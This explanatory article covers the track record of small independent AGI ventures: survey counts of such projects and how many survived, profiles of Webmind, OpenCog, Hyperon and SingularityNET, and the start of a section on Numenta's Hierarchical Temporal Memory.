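# The track record of small independent ventures that set out to build general AI

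## What an independent AGI venture is, and how many there have been

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as people can. Narrow AI is limited to a single field, like IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but could do almost nothing else. Most researchers settled on narrow systems because general ones looked too difficult and narrow ones had immediate uses. The minority who kept pursuing the older ambition of general AI formed their own field, with a society, a journal and a conference series. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the term AGI spread through the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin.

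Definitions of AGI differ over how capable a system has to be. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* requires human performance or better across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) allows a weaker sense, in which an AI can be general without being very sophisticated. The weaker sense makes it much easier to claim success. In 2016 Kimera, a company in Oregon, unveiled what it billed as the first commercially deployable AGI, a personal assistant called Nigel that was similar to Apple's Siri.

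An independent AGI venture is a company, nonprofit or project outside any large technology firm or frontier lab whose stated goal is to build AGI. Frontier labs are the few organisations that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A venture can stop being independent, as DeepMind did when Google bought it in 2014.

Some people fear that a small builder, meaning an individual or small team with modest resources, could one day produce a dangerous AI, perhaps by hitting on an idea that the large labs had missed. Fitzgerald and colleagues allow for the possibility that the first AGI might come from "a small, underfunded group that just happens to get lucky". This has not happened yet, so the nearest thing to past attempts is the record of people who have tried to build general AI on small budgets over a few decades, mostly with little success. With care,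 their results might yield a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, though whether these cases are comparable is a separate and harder question.

### The rival technical bets

The oldest approach is to write the knowledge down by hand. Engineers enter facts and rules in a formal language (cats are animals, animals need food), and a reasoning program chains them into conclusions that nobody entered (cats need food). Anyone can inspect each step. But people have to enter and foresee a great deal, and *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) lists this large design burden as the main drawback of starting from symbols. A cognitive architecture is a more ambitious design for a whole mind, which specifies memory, reasoning, learning and attention and how they interact. LIDA, a project at the University of Memphis, runs several kinds of memory and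 processing in a single repeating loop, based on a psychological theory in which the mind's contents share a common "global workspace". The people who build such systems are betting that AI lacks the right way of fitting the parts together. They have been at work for decades, but *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which favors the approach, acknowledges that no cognitive architecture has shown enough commercial promise to attract wide use or much money.

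Other builders copy the brain. *The whole brain architecture approach* argues that because the brain is a natural object, engineers can simulate its processes as they would any other physical system, and can judge the copy by how closely it reproduces the original. Builders who take this approach disagree about how much to copy. Blue Brain, a large academic project in Lausanne, set out to reconstruct the mouse brain in biological detail. The Californian companies Numenta and Vicarious copied only what they thought were the working principles of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain.

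The remaining bet is on scaling. A neural network consists of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, and training adjusts those strengths, example by example, until the network makes fewer errors. Scaling means training larger networks on more data with more computing power, in the expectation that general ability will come without anyone designing a mind. *AGI Research*, a briefing from the investment-data firm PitchBook (Javaheri, 2024), reported the AI researcher François Chollet's objection that size does not improve the ability to pick up new skills from little data. The alternatives it lists include cognitive architectures and neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The strongest systems of 2026 are still large neural networks, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that a handful of organisations build them.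 Five people with ordinary computers can at least attempt a cognitive architecture, but scaling is the one bet that a small venture cannot really make. Javaheri puts the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at more than $190 million.

### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to humanity as a whole, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. According to GCRI's summary, these projects had a presence in 30 countries, and the search covered 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and many keyword searches. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey, adding reader suggestions, the startup database Crunchbase and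 the code-sharing site GitHub as sources, and found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

Most of that increase came from a more thorough search. Of the 72 projects, 39 were new to the survey. Baum had missed 24 of these, which were already active in 2017, and the other 15 had started since. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimate that they would have found 13 of the 39 using only the 2017 search methods.

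The survey included projects that described their aim as AGI or were doing research towards something that would count as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. These included university cognitive architectures and brain simulations as well as startups. The survey left out most work on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks, unless the people doing it said that they wanted AGI. This was partly because there were far too many deep learning projects to review individually. The survey therefore covers little of the method that went on to produce the most capable systems.

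Fitzgerald and colleagues then read each project's publications, website, press coverage and staff profiles on LinkedIn, and classified it under seven headings: type of institution, open-source code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. This involved judgement, and they call their results "one take" on a field with unclear boundaries. Because they searched mainly in English and used only public information, they treat their count of 72 projects as a minimum.

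Of the 72 projects, 39 were at least partly inside private corporations, 15 in universities, 6 in nonprofits, 6 in publicly traded companies and 3 in governments, while 7 had no institution. These figures add up to 76 because four projects were in two kinds of institution. Counting each project once, 50 were in private companies or nonprofits or had no institution. That is a fair first estimate of the number of independent AGI ventures in 2020, though it includes OpenAI, which was already large, and Soar, a University of Michigan project with a company attached.

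Nearly all of them were tiny.

| Size class | Full-time staff (approximate) | Projects active in 2017 | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 |

In 2020, 53 of the 72 projects had the equivalent of about 15 full-time people or fewer. Staff numbers are only a guide to project size, because the coders also weighed funding, publications, part-time help and technical accomplishments. The smallest projects were hobbies that took less than one person's working week. The four large ones were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium. Vicarious and a Microsoft research group made up the medium-large class. Fitzgerald and colleagues use size as a proxy for the capacity to build AGI,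 but warn that it may be misleading because talent, money, computing power and the soundness of the technical idea also matter, and outsiders can seldom see them.

The 72 exclude another 39 projects, listed in a separate appendix, that professed an interest in AGI but showed little or no work on it. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe most of these as small corporate projects, although a good part of the appendix consists of reading lists, student exercises and hobby code, including a checkers program and a library for handling dates and times. Among the companies, MetaQuants advertised an investment platform with AGI inside it, PeakPerformance a computing framework, and Cognitive Biotechnology new medical treatments. None of the three had a working website. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that some projects used the term to draw attention, for instance through search engines. They add that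 they can only report an absence of public evidence, and that some of the 39 may have been doing real work privately.

Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence that year: Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. Fitzgerald and colleagues found them later by comparing founding dates with archived copies of their websites. Mind Simulation, a Russian laboratory, says it was founded in 2014 but put its site online in 2020. Each company may have been hiding deliberately, which startups call stealth mode, or may just have been slow to make a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues guess from the 2017 figure that about six more projects were active but not publicly visible in 2020.

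### How many survived

Of the 70 projects now known to have been active in 2017, 57 (81 percent) were still active in 2020. That survival rate is suspiciously high for a population made up mostly of tiny groups.

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active in 2020 if it had produced any visible update between 2018 and 2020, even a blog post or a revised web page. The update did not have to show progress on AGI, because a team might keep its research private. A project that posted once in January 2018 and then disbanded would therefore count as active. The projects listed as active include Uber AI Labs, which Uber had closed by the time the survey came out, and Brain2Bot, a Nevada company that ran from 2015 to 2019.

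The way the 70 projects were found also makes their survival rate look too high. Baum listed 45 of them in 2017, before anyone knew which would last, and 33 of those (73 percent) were active in 2020. The other 25 were found only in the 2020 searches, and 24 of them (96 percent) were active. A search in 2020 mostly finds projects that still exist. Fitzgerald and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed many dead projects, because Crunchbase and GitHub profiles tend to stay online after the work stops. The gap between the two rates suggests that they missed some, though part of it may be because university groups made up much of the 2017 list and fared badly over the next three years. The 73 percent figure is still the safer one, although the generous rule about updates inflates it too.

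Twelve projects on Baum's list had stopped showing signs of activity. Eight were at universities, where the leader had usually moved to another job or retired. One belonged to Singapore's defence research agency and ended when its leader left. The other three were corporate: Maluuba of Montréal, which Microsoft bought and dissolved; Real AI of Hong Kong; and VICTOR, a small American company's main project, which its makers called an "emotion chip". In most cases the updates simply stopped, and none of the stated reasons was technical failure.

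### Some lesser-known companies

The best documented endings among the small companies are undramatic. Gary Marcus, Kenneth Stanley and Zoubin Ghahramani founded Geometric Intelligence in 2014, with support from New York University, to build on Marcus's ideas about learning from less data than deep learning needs. Uber bought it in 2016 and made it the core of Uber AI Labs, then shut the lab in 2020 while cutting 3,000 jobs during the pandemic. Răzvan Flavius Panda set up Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions as a Dublin company in September 2017. It dissolved in March 2020, and Panda carried on with the project's GitHub pages. Srikanth Srinivas started Astrum in 2019, aiming to make AGI a reality within a decade. Within about a year he had taken a job at Scale AI, which may have left Astrum with no full-time staff.

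Companies still going in 2020 commonly kept AGI as a distant goal and sold something much narrower in the meantime. NNAISENSE, in Lugano, had the well-known scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and a Director of Artificial General Intelligence, Bas Steunebrink, but its business was neural networks for inspecting, modelling and controlling industrial processes. It was one of the sturdier small companies in the survey, having raised a second major round of investment and grown into the medium size class. Curious AI, which Harri Valpola founded in Finland in 2015, wanted to generalise its machine-learning components into a "digital co-worker" capable of human-level knowledge work. On its homepage, it offered customers immediate savings on their existing IT systems. It was one of only three of the 72 projects to give profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit corporations.

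Other ventures made bolder claims with less public work to support them. New Sapience, whose founding Fitzgerald and colleagues could date only to "either 2005 or 2014", proposed to build thinking machines by scaling up a chatbot service. Susaro, Richard Loosemore's company, promised a radical departure from conventional AI, but its GitHub page held no code. Kimera added a cryptocurrency to its assistant Nigel, and users earned coins by generating sensor data. ORBAI, which Brent Oster founded in 2018, filed a patent on NeuroCAD, the tool it meant to use to build AGI, and began with narrow products. It expected to reach true AGI by 2025, but the strongest systems of 2026 come from other companies.

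These profiles describe NNAISENSE, Curious AI, New Sapience, Susaro, Kimera and ORBAI as they were in 2020, so they don't show which are still trading in 2026. Investment data that Javaheri published in October 2024 provides more recent information on two other companies.

Sanctuary AI has come closest to success. Suzanne Gildert and Geordie Rose founded it in Canada in 2018 to build "synths", artificial humans indistinguishable from real ones in body, mind and feeling. By 2020 the company also described its goal in more commercial terms, as general-purpose robots able to do most economically valuable work. By September 2024 it had raised $118.7 million, while OpenAI had raised about 95 times as much. Sanctuary held 50 active patent documents and OpenAI held 15, but patents are a poor guide to capability, as this comparison suggests.

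Akin, the Australian company behind Core AI, is more typical. Its founder, Liesl Yearsly, had earlier run a chatbot company that IBM acquired. Akin worked on AI to manage space habitats, provide long-term companionship and help people organise their home lives. It had received $3.6 million in funding by September 2024. Using a statistical model, PitchBook put Akin's chance of a successful exit (a sale or stock-market listing) at 87 percent, nearly all of it through a takeover, and Sanctuary AI's at 96 percent. Investors in both companies might therefore do well without either company getting anywhere near AGI.

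### Since 2020

No later survey like GCRI's seems to have appeared. The closest is the PitchBook briefing, in which Javaheri counted 74 companies in "AGI research" as of October 2024. That total is close to the 2020 survey's 72 only by coincidence. PitchBook's category includes Databricks, a data-management business, and model developers such as Mistral and Cohere, while hobbyists and university groups would rarely appear in a database of investments. Epoch AI still updates its company data, most recently in November 2026, but it tracks the leading firms. The 2020 list remains the fullest count of small ventures, and it predates ChatGPT by two years.

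## From Webmind to OpenCog Hyperon

Two of the 72 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found active in 2020, OpenCog and SingularityNET, belong to a line of ventures that Ben Goertzel has led since 1997. The first was Webmind, a company that collapsed in 2001. Novamente, the open-source OpenCog project and SingularityNET, which raised its money by selling a digital currency, followed. The current project is Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog. The central idea has hardly changed since Webmind. Goertzel thinks that a mind consists of many different processes that work on a shared store of knowledge and make up for each other's weaknesses. Much of the engineering since 1997 has gone into making such a system run fast enough to test.

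### Webmind, 1997 to 2001

Goertzel was an academic in mathematics, psychology and computer science. He had written four books on what he called the psynet model, in which the mind is a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another. The model did not specify how to build anything. His first prototype, in 1994, used up the computer's memory and did little else. He then saw the internet as a way to spread the agents over many machines. In 1997 he and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst who had come across his writing online, set up a company called Intelligenesis. They later renamed it Webmind Inc., after its software.

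*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), an essay dated a week after Webmind closed, gives an unusually frank account of how the company paid its bills. Pazer's family provided seed money in early 1998, enough for about three months. A *Wall Street Journal* column then brought in wealthy readers, followed by a loan from a friend and an investment from a small Chicago venture capital firm. One partner in that firm used to pitch Webmind as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", since even a failure would give the investor a good story about a swindle. More than once, the money arrived a couple of hours before the payroll went out. In 1999 Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, became chief executive and brought in his own money and that of his associates. At its peak the company had 130 staff, about 60 of them in Belo Horizonte, Brazil,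 which would have put it in the largest size class used by Fitzgerald and colleagues.

Webmind planned to sell simpler software while it built the thinking machine. Its first product combined news with price data to predict financial markets. Rogers reported in the trade press that the company showed its technology at a financial technology fair in New York. It expected firms to pay for anything that promised an edge, but most didn't. Goertzel found that a better market predictor is almost impossible to sell because so many frauds and self-deceived clever people are already selling one. Webmind turned to sorting documents into categories, and by 2000 it had a few customers, including the American office of a large Swiss bank. Goertzel put the sorter's accuracy at 98 percent, against 40 to 60 percent for its rivals, but he was rating his own product, and it did not win many deals.

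The thinking machine itself, which the company called the AI Engine, went through several designs. At first the staff spent most of their effort getting agents on different computers to work together. This was more tedious than they expected, and they also concluded that a really smart system would need billions of agents. From 1999 they concentrated on what each kind of agent should do. They borrowed heavily from other theories of AI, especially that of Pei Wang, their first paid employee, who had designed a reasoning system called NARS. (NARS outlived Webmind and was also on the 2020 list.) One set of agents found loose associations between ideas, which a reasoning module used as hints. An evolutionary module produced new concepts for the reasoning module to evaluate. Goertzel recalls thinking that real intelligence was "just around the corner". But the growing variety of agents put too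 much strain on the code, and a team in Brazil rewrote the core from scratch. The team was led by Cassio Pennachin, who was 21 when Goertzel hired him through an online job advertisement.

The staff had also hoped that the system would learn language by extracting patterns from text. That worked poorly, so they used databases of rules written by linguists instead. Large neural networks have since learned language from text, with a different method and far more data and computing power, so Webmind's original aim was reasonable even though its technique failed. The company's next idea was to treat the AI Engine as a baby that would learn by acting in a small digital world. It would understand moving house, for instance, by comparing it to moving a file between directories. This part was not working when the company closed.

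The staff completed version 0.5 of the AI Engine at the start of 2001. It was the first version to combine all the modules, and it had millions of nodes and billions of links. Its hundreds of interacting settings were very hard to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. These two problems made each other worse, since finding good settings requires many trial runs. One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most critical parts of the 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines of a faster programming language, and Goertzel became optimistic again.

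Webmind Inc. shut on April 2, 2001, before its AI Engine was finished. In its announcement that bankruptcy was "extremely likely", the company said that an overseas media firm had cancelled a multimillion-dollar investment while the two sides were arranging the transfer. Siciliano's contacts promised more money, but much of that also fell through when one investor became caught up in a minor scandal. In the same announcement, Webmind described the AI Engine as the world's most advanced AI system and said it was scheduled for completion in mid-2002.

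Goertzel blames bad luck, weak marketing and the lack of a popular product, and says that he should have asked for five years of funding in 1998, when investors might have agreed. He calls the machine three-quarters finished, which is hard to accept because nobody had been able to teach it much and the component meant to connect its words to experience had never run. The missing investment would have kept the company alive for a while, but investors would have been funding a research project of unknown length.

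### Novamente and OpenCog

More than 30 of the Brazilian engineers and a handful of people in New York kept working after the collapse, hoping for a successor company. In June 2001 Goertzel's email *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001) invited members of a mailing list to invest in a firm that would apply Webmind's technology to data on genes and proteins. According to Wikipedia's *Ben Goertzel*, the financier Jeffrey Epstein's foundation also gave him $100,000 for AGI research that year.

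Novamente was the successor that lasted. Its team included Goertzel, Pennachin, Wang and Andre Senna, who later became one of Hyperon's main developers. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the main engineering change as swapping the order of two loops. Webmind went through its agents one at a time and let each do its various jobs, while Novamente went through jobs such as reasoning or pattern-finding one at a time and applied each to a central store of knowledge. Novamente's arrangement suits ordinary computers, which keep their memory separate from their processor. Webmind's would have suited a machine with many thousands of small independent processors, which hardly anyone had.

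Novamente produced research papers and a few limited practical applications, especially in language processing and signal analysis, but not a general AI. In 2008 its developers released large parts of the code as OpenCog, which anyone could use and modify, and outside contributors began to build on it. The most important addition was probably Linas Vepstas's tool for finding patterns in the knowledge store, which grew into something close to a programming language. Unlike Webmind, which could go bankrupt, an open-source project can continue for as long as a few people care about it.

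Goertzel also became an organiser of the field, and his influence on it is easier to demonstrate than the success of his software. He was for a time research director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, and he chairs the AGI Society, which has run the AGI Conference since 2008. Its speakers have included Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, both leading figures in machine learning.

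By about 2020 OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale well, problems that would have been familiar at Webmind. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, so that the two kinds of AI could work together. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog was much slower than the neural networks, especially when they ran on graphics chips. Several of the developers decided to start again almost from nothing, and the result was Hyperon.

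### How the design works

OpenCog is built around the Atomspace, a shared store of knowledge. It is a network of nodes and links, both of which the developers call atoms. One node might stand for cats and another for animals, with a link between them to record that cats are animals. Atoms carry weights, which can show, for example, how probable a statement is. A link can connect more than two things. It can also point to another link, which lets the Atomspace hold a statement about a statement, such as "Ann doubts that cats are loyal". The network can also store programs, so the system can examine its own procedures in the same way as its facts.

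Several processes work on the Atomspace. The reasoning process is called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), after a 2008 book by Goertzel, Matthew Iklé and two others. In classical logic, "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply "all A are C", but most everyday knowledge holds only some of the time. PLN attaches probabilities to such statements and calculates the probability of the conclusion.

Suppose the system knows that 60 percent of students cycle and that 70 percent of cyclists own a helmet, and wants to know how many students own one. It also knows that in the whole population 20 percent of people cycle and 22 percent own a helmet. The students fall into two groups, those who cycle and those who don't, so the calculation is:

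P(helmet | student) = P(cyclist | student) × P(helmet | cyclist) + P(non-cyclist | student) × P(helmet | non-cyclist)

The only missing number is the share of non-cyclists with helmets. Cyclists with helmets make up 0.20 × 0.70 = 14 percent of the population, which leaves 8 percent who own a helmet but don't cycle. Non-cyclists are 80 percent of the population, so one in ten of them has a helmet. The answer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, or 46 percent.

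This assumes that students who cycle are as likely to own helmets as cyclists in general, which might be false. If students are more careless, 46 percent is too high, and such errors can build up over a long chain of inferences. PLN therefore keeps a second number for each statement, reflecting how much evidence there is for it, so that the system can treat a well-supported 46 percent differently from a guess. A large store of knowledge may also contain contradictions, and in classical logic a single contradiction allows a reasoner to prove anything. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel maintains that PLN is equivalent to a type of logic that can contain contradictions without this happening.

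A second process, MOSES, searches for useful programs by a method loosely based on evolution. For example, to tell sick patients from healthy ones using measurements of their genes, MOSES begins with a very simple program and scores its answers. It rewrites the program in a standard form, to avoid spending time on different versions that do the same thing, and then lists possible changes, such as adding or removing a condition or replacing an "and" with an "or". It tries many combinations of these changes and identifies which ones tend to occur together in the highest-scoring programs. New candidates follow that pattern, and the best of them become starting points for another round. Ordinary evolutionary search makes its changes more or less at random, while MOSES is meant to use earlier results to guide its search.

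Both PLN and MOSES soon have far more possibilities than they can examine. A network with a million atoms contains about 500 billion pairs, any of which might be worth reasoning about. Attention allocation, or ECAN, is supposed to narrow the choice by working like a small economy. Each atom has a short-term importance, which determines whether other processes look at it now, and a long-term importance, which determines whether it stays in memory. An atom earns importance when a process makes good use of it and gives some up as rent while it remains in focus. Some of its importance also spreads to linked atoms, much as thinking about a dentist might bring toothache to mind. Atoms that stay unimportant for long enough are dropped from memory.

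Goertzel's case for general AI rests on how these parts work together, which he calls cognitive synergy, since none of them would make a general AI by itself. He argues that when one process gets stuck, another can convert the problem into a different form and make progress. If PLN has too many possible chains of inference to follow, MOSES might find a pattern in the raw data that suggests which chain to try. If MOSES has too many possible programs, PLN might rule some out using what the system already knows. Goertzel and colleagues believe that the brain does something similar by moving a problem from one type of memory to another. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), Goertzel defined mathematically what it means for one process to be stuck and for another to help it.

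### What Hyperon changes

Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and the idea of synergy. The main new element is MeTTa, a purpose-built programming language. Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because he had seen people realise after 30 years that they had spent their careers on the language instead of on AGI. He defends MeTTa by saying that the team had already built several systems in other languages, and so had a good idea of what it needed.

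A MeTTa program is a collection of expressions that sit in the Atomspace along with everything else. The most important operation is to search for expressions that fit a pattern. Here is a very small program:

```
(Rex is a dog)
(Tom is a cat)
! (match &self ($x is a dog) (feed $x))
```

The first two lines add facts to the Atomspace. The exclamation mark makes the third line run immediately. That line searches the program's own Atomspace, `&self`, for anything that matches "`$x` is a dog", where `$x` is a variable. It finds Rex, replaces `$x` with Rex in the last expression, and returns `(feed Rex)`.

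MeTTa goes beyond an ordinary database query because stored expressions can contain variables too, so a general rule and a particular question can match if there is a consistent way to fill in the blanks on both sides. Potapov says that the team built its own query engine because no existing one supported this. MeTTa programs are also part of the network that they search, so one program can inspect or rewrite another, or itself. Writing OpenCog's reasoning rules in MeTTa lets the system reason about them as it does about any other knowledge, whereas it could only run them if they were written in a general-purpose language such as Python. Goertzel and colleagues hope that this will eventually allow a system to improve its own code.

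MeTTa also separates searching from acting on the results, which the older system had mixed together. Vepstas's pattern-finding tool in OpenCog could change the Atomspace in the middle of a search. In Hyperon the search only finds matches, and the surrounding MeTTa program handles them. This should make programs easier to follow, though it does not by itself make the system more intelligent.

Speed was the other reason for starting again. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a partnership that includes SingularityNET, released Hyperon's first alpha, an early version for developers to try out, at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon. Goertzel told DL Research that a new component called MORK makes the Atomspace fast, and that another, DAS, spreads it over clusters of computers. His interviewer called the language engine "production-ready". A reply on the developers' own forum was more cautious.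 Sandra (2025), a user there, had asked whether the framework could run on the alliance's new test network, launched alongside it, and the first answer was "not yet". The same reply described fast and scalable versions of the Atomspace as something the framework "aims to deliver".

### Does the synergy exist?

The main objection to this work is that nobody has measured the synergy. In principle, this would not be difficult. One could run the complete system on a set of tasks, then switch off PLN, MOSES or attention allocation in turn and see how far the results fall. If the parts help each other, the whole system should do much better than the best of its parts given the same computing time. No such test of Hyperon seems to have been published, nor any results on standard AI benchmarks. The closest evidence from the older system is a case study, *Speculative Scientific Inference* (2015),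 by Goertzel and colleagues, which used evolutionary search to find patterns in gene data and PLN to generalise from them. It shows that the two methods can work together on a real problem, but not how much each improves the other's results.

There is also reason to doubt that combining the components would help much. PLN and MOSES get stuck for much the same reason: the number of possibilities grows explosively with the size of the problem. When one gets stuck, the other may get stuck at the same point, and running it uses computing time. Each connection between parts also adds settings to tune, which was half of what was wrong with Webmind's AI Engine. Still, people do seem to solve problems by switching between kinds of thinking, for example by drawing a picture when the algebra fails, so synergy is a sensible hypothesis, even though this doesn't show whether these particular components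 have it.

The developers themselves are now fairly tentative about how to make the system's parts work together. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a new learning method for PRIMUS, the design for a mind that they are building inside Hyperon. It concedes that having all the parts work with probabilities "doesn't go far enough" to make them cooperate, and offers a further mathematical framework as the "current hypothesis" about what would. How to join the parts together was also a central question for Webmind, and it was still open in December 2024.

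They blame the software's slowness on the hardware. Goertzel says that the technology of the late 1990s could not support a system like Webmind, and he has been working with two companies, Simuli and TrueAGI, on a chip that does its processing inside the memory. The argument has some merit, because graphics chips are very good at the regular arithmetic that neural networks need and much worse at following links around an irregular network. Neural networks have therefore had an advantage that does not depend on their being the better theory of mind. But hardware improved enormously between 2001 and 2020, and OpenCog was still too slow in 2020. The theory cannot be shown to be right or wrong until a version of the design runs fast enough to be tested properly, and this has been the case for about 25 years.

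### Paying for it with tokens

Webmind shut down because its investors withdrew their support. SingularityNET, which Goertzel launched in 2017, raised money that is much harder to withdraw. It is an online marketplace where developers can offer AI services and customers pay for them in the company's own digital token. A blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, tracks ownership. SingularityNET raised money by creating a supply of tokens and selling some to the public before the marketplace had much to offer.

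The sale of the token, called AGI, raised $36 million in December 2017. finews.asia reported that it took 66 seconds, which the company's press release, reprinted by FinSMEs (2017), rounded down to 60. SingularityNET said that demand had reached $361 million and that it had capped how much each person could buy.

Most of the buyers, like most of Webmind's backers, were in no position to judge a cognitive architecture, but they bought on different terms. A token of this kind is not a share, so its owner has no vote on the company's management and no claim on its profits. An owner who loses faith can sell it to someone else, and the price may fall, but the company keeps the original money. A falling price does reduce the value of any tokens the company has kept. Selling tokens therefore frees a venture from impatient investors, and also from anyone with the power to demand results. SingularityNET's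 offshoots have sold tokens too. City A.M.'s *SingularityDAO Launchpad’s debut project NuNet closes $2m sale in 90 seconds* reports on a sale by one of them, a computing project.

Publicity helped the main sale. The month before it, Goertzel appeared at Web Summit with Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, where he was also chief scientist. Wikipedia's caption to a photograph of the event calls Sophia the "Chief Humanoid" of both companies. Sophia became far better known than OpenCog. But an expressive face can make quite simple software look impressive, and a conversation on a stage is poor evidence of general intelligence because the audience can't tell how much of it is scripted.

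Goertzel considered decentralised digital money in the 1990s but dropped the idea because he thought it would take too long to compete with Visa and Mastercard. He jokes that if he had seen its potential for speculation, he would have invented Bitcoin and Hyperon would be far better funded.

In March 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain companies, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Owners of SingularityNET's and Ocean's tokens could exchange them at fixed rates for Fetch.ai's token, FET, which the alliance planned to rename ASI. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains that the companies did not create a new currency. Most exchanges still list the token as FET. Each organisation kept its own management, and a fourth, CUDOS, joined that September. Sharing a token meant that the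 value of SingularityNET's currency now depended partly on what its partners did.

The arrangement lasted about a year and a half. In October 2025 Ocean left, saying it wanted control over its own funding. By then about 81 percent of Ocean's tokens had become FET. The quarrel that followed was mainly about a large reserve of tokens that Ocean had said was for "community incentives". According to the ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, a body that grew out of Ocean's community fund converted 661 million Ocean tokens into FET in July 2025 and later raised about $22.4 million. The alliance asked who had authorised this and who stood to benefit. Ocean says the fund was independent and outside its control. According to Forkast, Ocean also complained that the alliance was slow, bureaucratic and more interested in show than in products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute that.

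Fetch.ai then sued Ocean. Its lawyer said in CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* that Ocean had misled its partners and made millions of dollars that should have gone to the community. Ocean's lawyer called it "a very strange lawsuit" designed for social media, and said that Ocean would contest it. The dispute has no bearing on whether Hyperon works, but Hyperon's main sponsor belongs to the alliance, and a fight over tokens can take up attention and money that would otherwise go into research.

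SingularityNET has meanwhile spent heavily on hardware. Decrypt's *SingularityNET Puts $53 Million Toward an AI ‘Supercomputer’ and New Data Centers* describes a plan for modular computing centres to support AGI research. The $53 million is a large sum for a small venture, but less than a third of Javaheri's estimate of what Google spent on training Gemini Ultra alone. In September 2025 IT Brief UK reported that SingularityNET's computing arm had a new chief executive, who was to turn it into "a revenue-generating organisation in its own right". This resembles Webmind's plan to pay for its research by selling something simpler, though SingularityNET would sell computing power rather than market predictions.

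### Goertzel's forecasts

Goertzel has often set dates for his goals, so his predictions can be checked. The earliest was for a Webmind prototype that the public could try on his website in mid-1997. *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008), a hostile blog post, quotes this promise and says the only surviving online demonstration of the technology had become a spam site for investment advice. By Goertzel's own account, he began writing that version of the software only in April 1997, and a colleague took over most of the programming in September. The next date was mid-2002, for the completed AI Engine with human-level intelligence. The company closed more than a year before the deadline, and its successors never completed the engine either. The post criticizes this as hubris and concludes that Webmind's promises "never came close to being realized". That is fair about the thinking machine,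 although the company did sell working software to a few customers.

Goertzel has continued to make forecasts. In *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, published by Electronic Specifier, he wrote that a breakthrough to human-level AGI was possible in 2026 but more likely in 2027 or 2028. He did not expect it to come from making current language models larger, and named Hyperon among the alternatives. He also predicted that AI in general, not Hyperon in particular, would contribute to famous unsolved problems in mathematics in 2026, perhaps including the Millennium Prize problems.

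In February 2026 Goertzel told CoinDesk (*The human brain's edge is fading*, 2026) that AI would overtake people at high-level thinking about markets in about two years. By then he was involved in another market-prediction project, Quantium, which forecasts how much bitcoin's price will fluctuate. His estimates of when a thinking machine will arrive have stayed short. In April 2001 he said it was a little over a year away, and at the start of 2026 he said it was one or two years away.

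## Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, has spent decades on the idea that intelligence comes from one process repeated many times. This is nearly the opposite of Goertzel's approach, which is to build a mind out of many different processes. Hawkins took the idea from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who argued that the neocortex has much the same structure whether it deals with sight, touch or language, and so probably does much the same thing everywhere. If he was right, anyone who worked out what one small patch does would have most of what they needed to build an intelligent machine.

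Hawkins described this programme in his 2004 popular book, *On Intelligence*, and founded Numenta the following year to carry it out. His co-founders were Donna Dubinsky, a former chief executive of Palm, and Dileep George, who later left to co-found Vicarious. The founders and other private investors supplied most of the early money, which let the company spend years on neuroscience without much revenue.

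### How Hierarchical Temporal Memory works

Numenta's first theory, Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), treats the neocortex as a memory for sequences. An HTM system stores patterns in the order they arrive and uses them to predict what will come next. Numenta changed the details several times, and this version dates from about 2010. The company's commercial software generally used a single level instead of a hierarchy.

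An encoder first turns each input, such as the temperature of a machine, into a string of ones and zeros, so that similar temperatures share many ones. The string feeds a sheet of 2,048 small groups of cells, which Numenta calls minicolumns. The 40 minicolumns whose connections best match the input become active. The result is called a sparse distributed representation, sparse because only about 2 percent of the minicolumns are active and distributed because no single minicolumn stands for the input.

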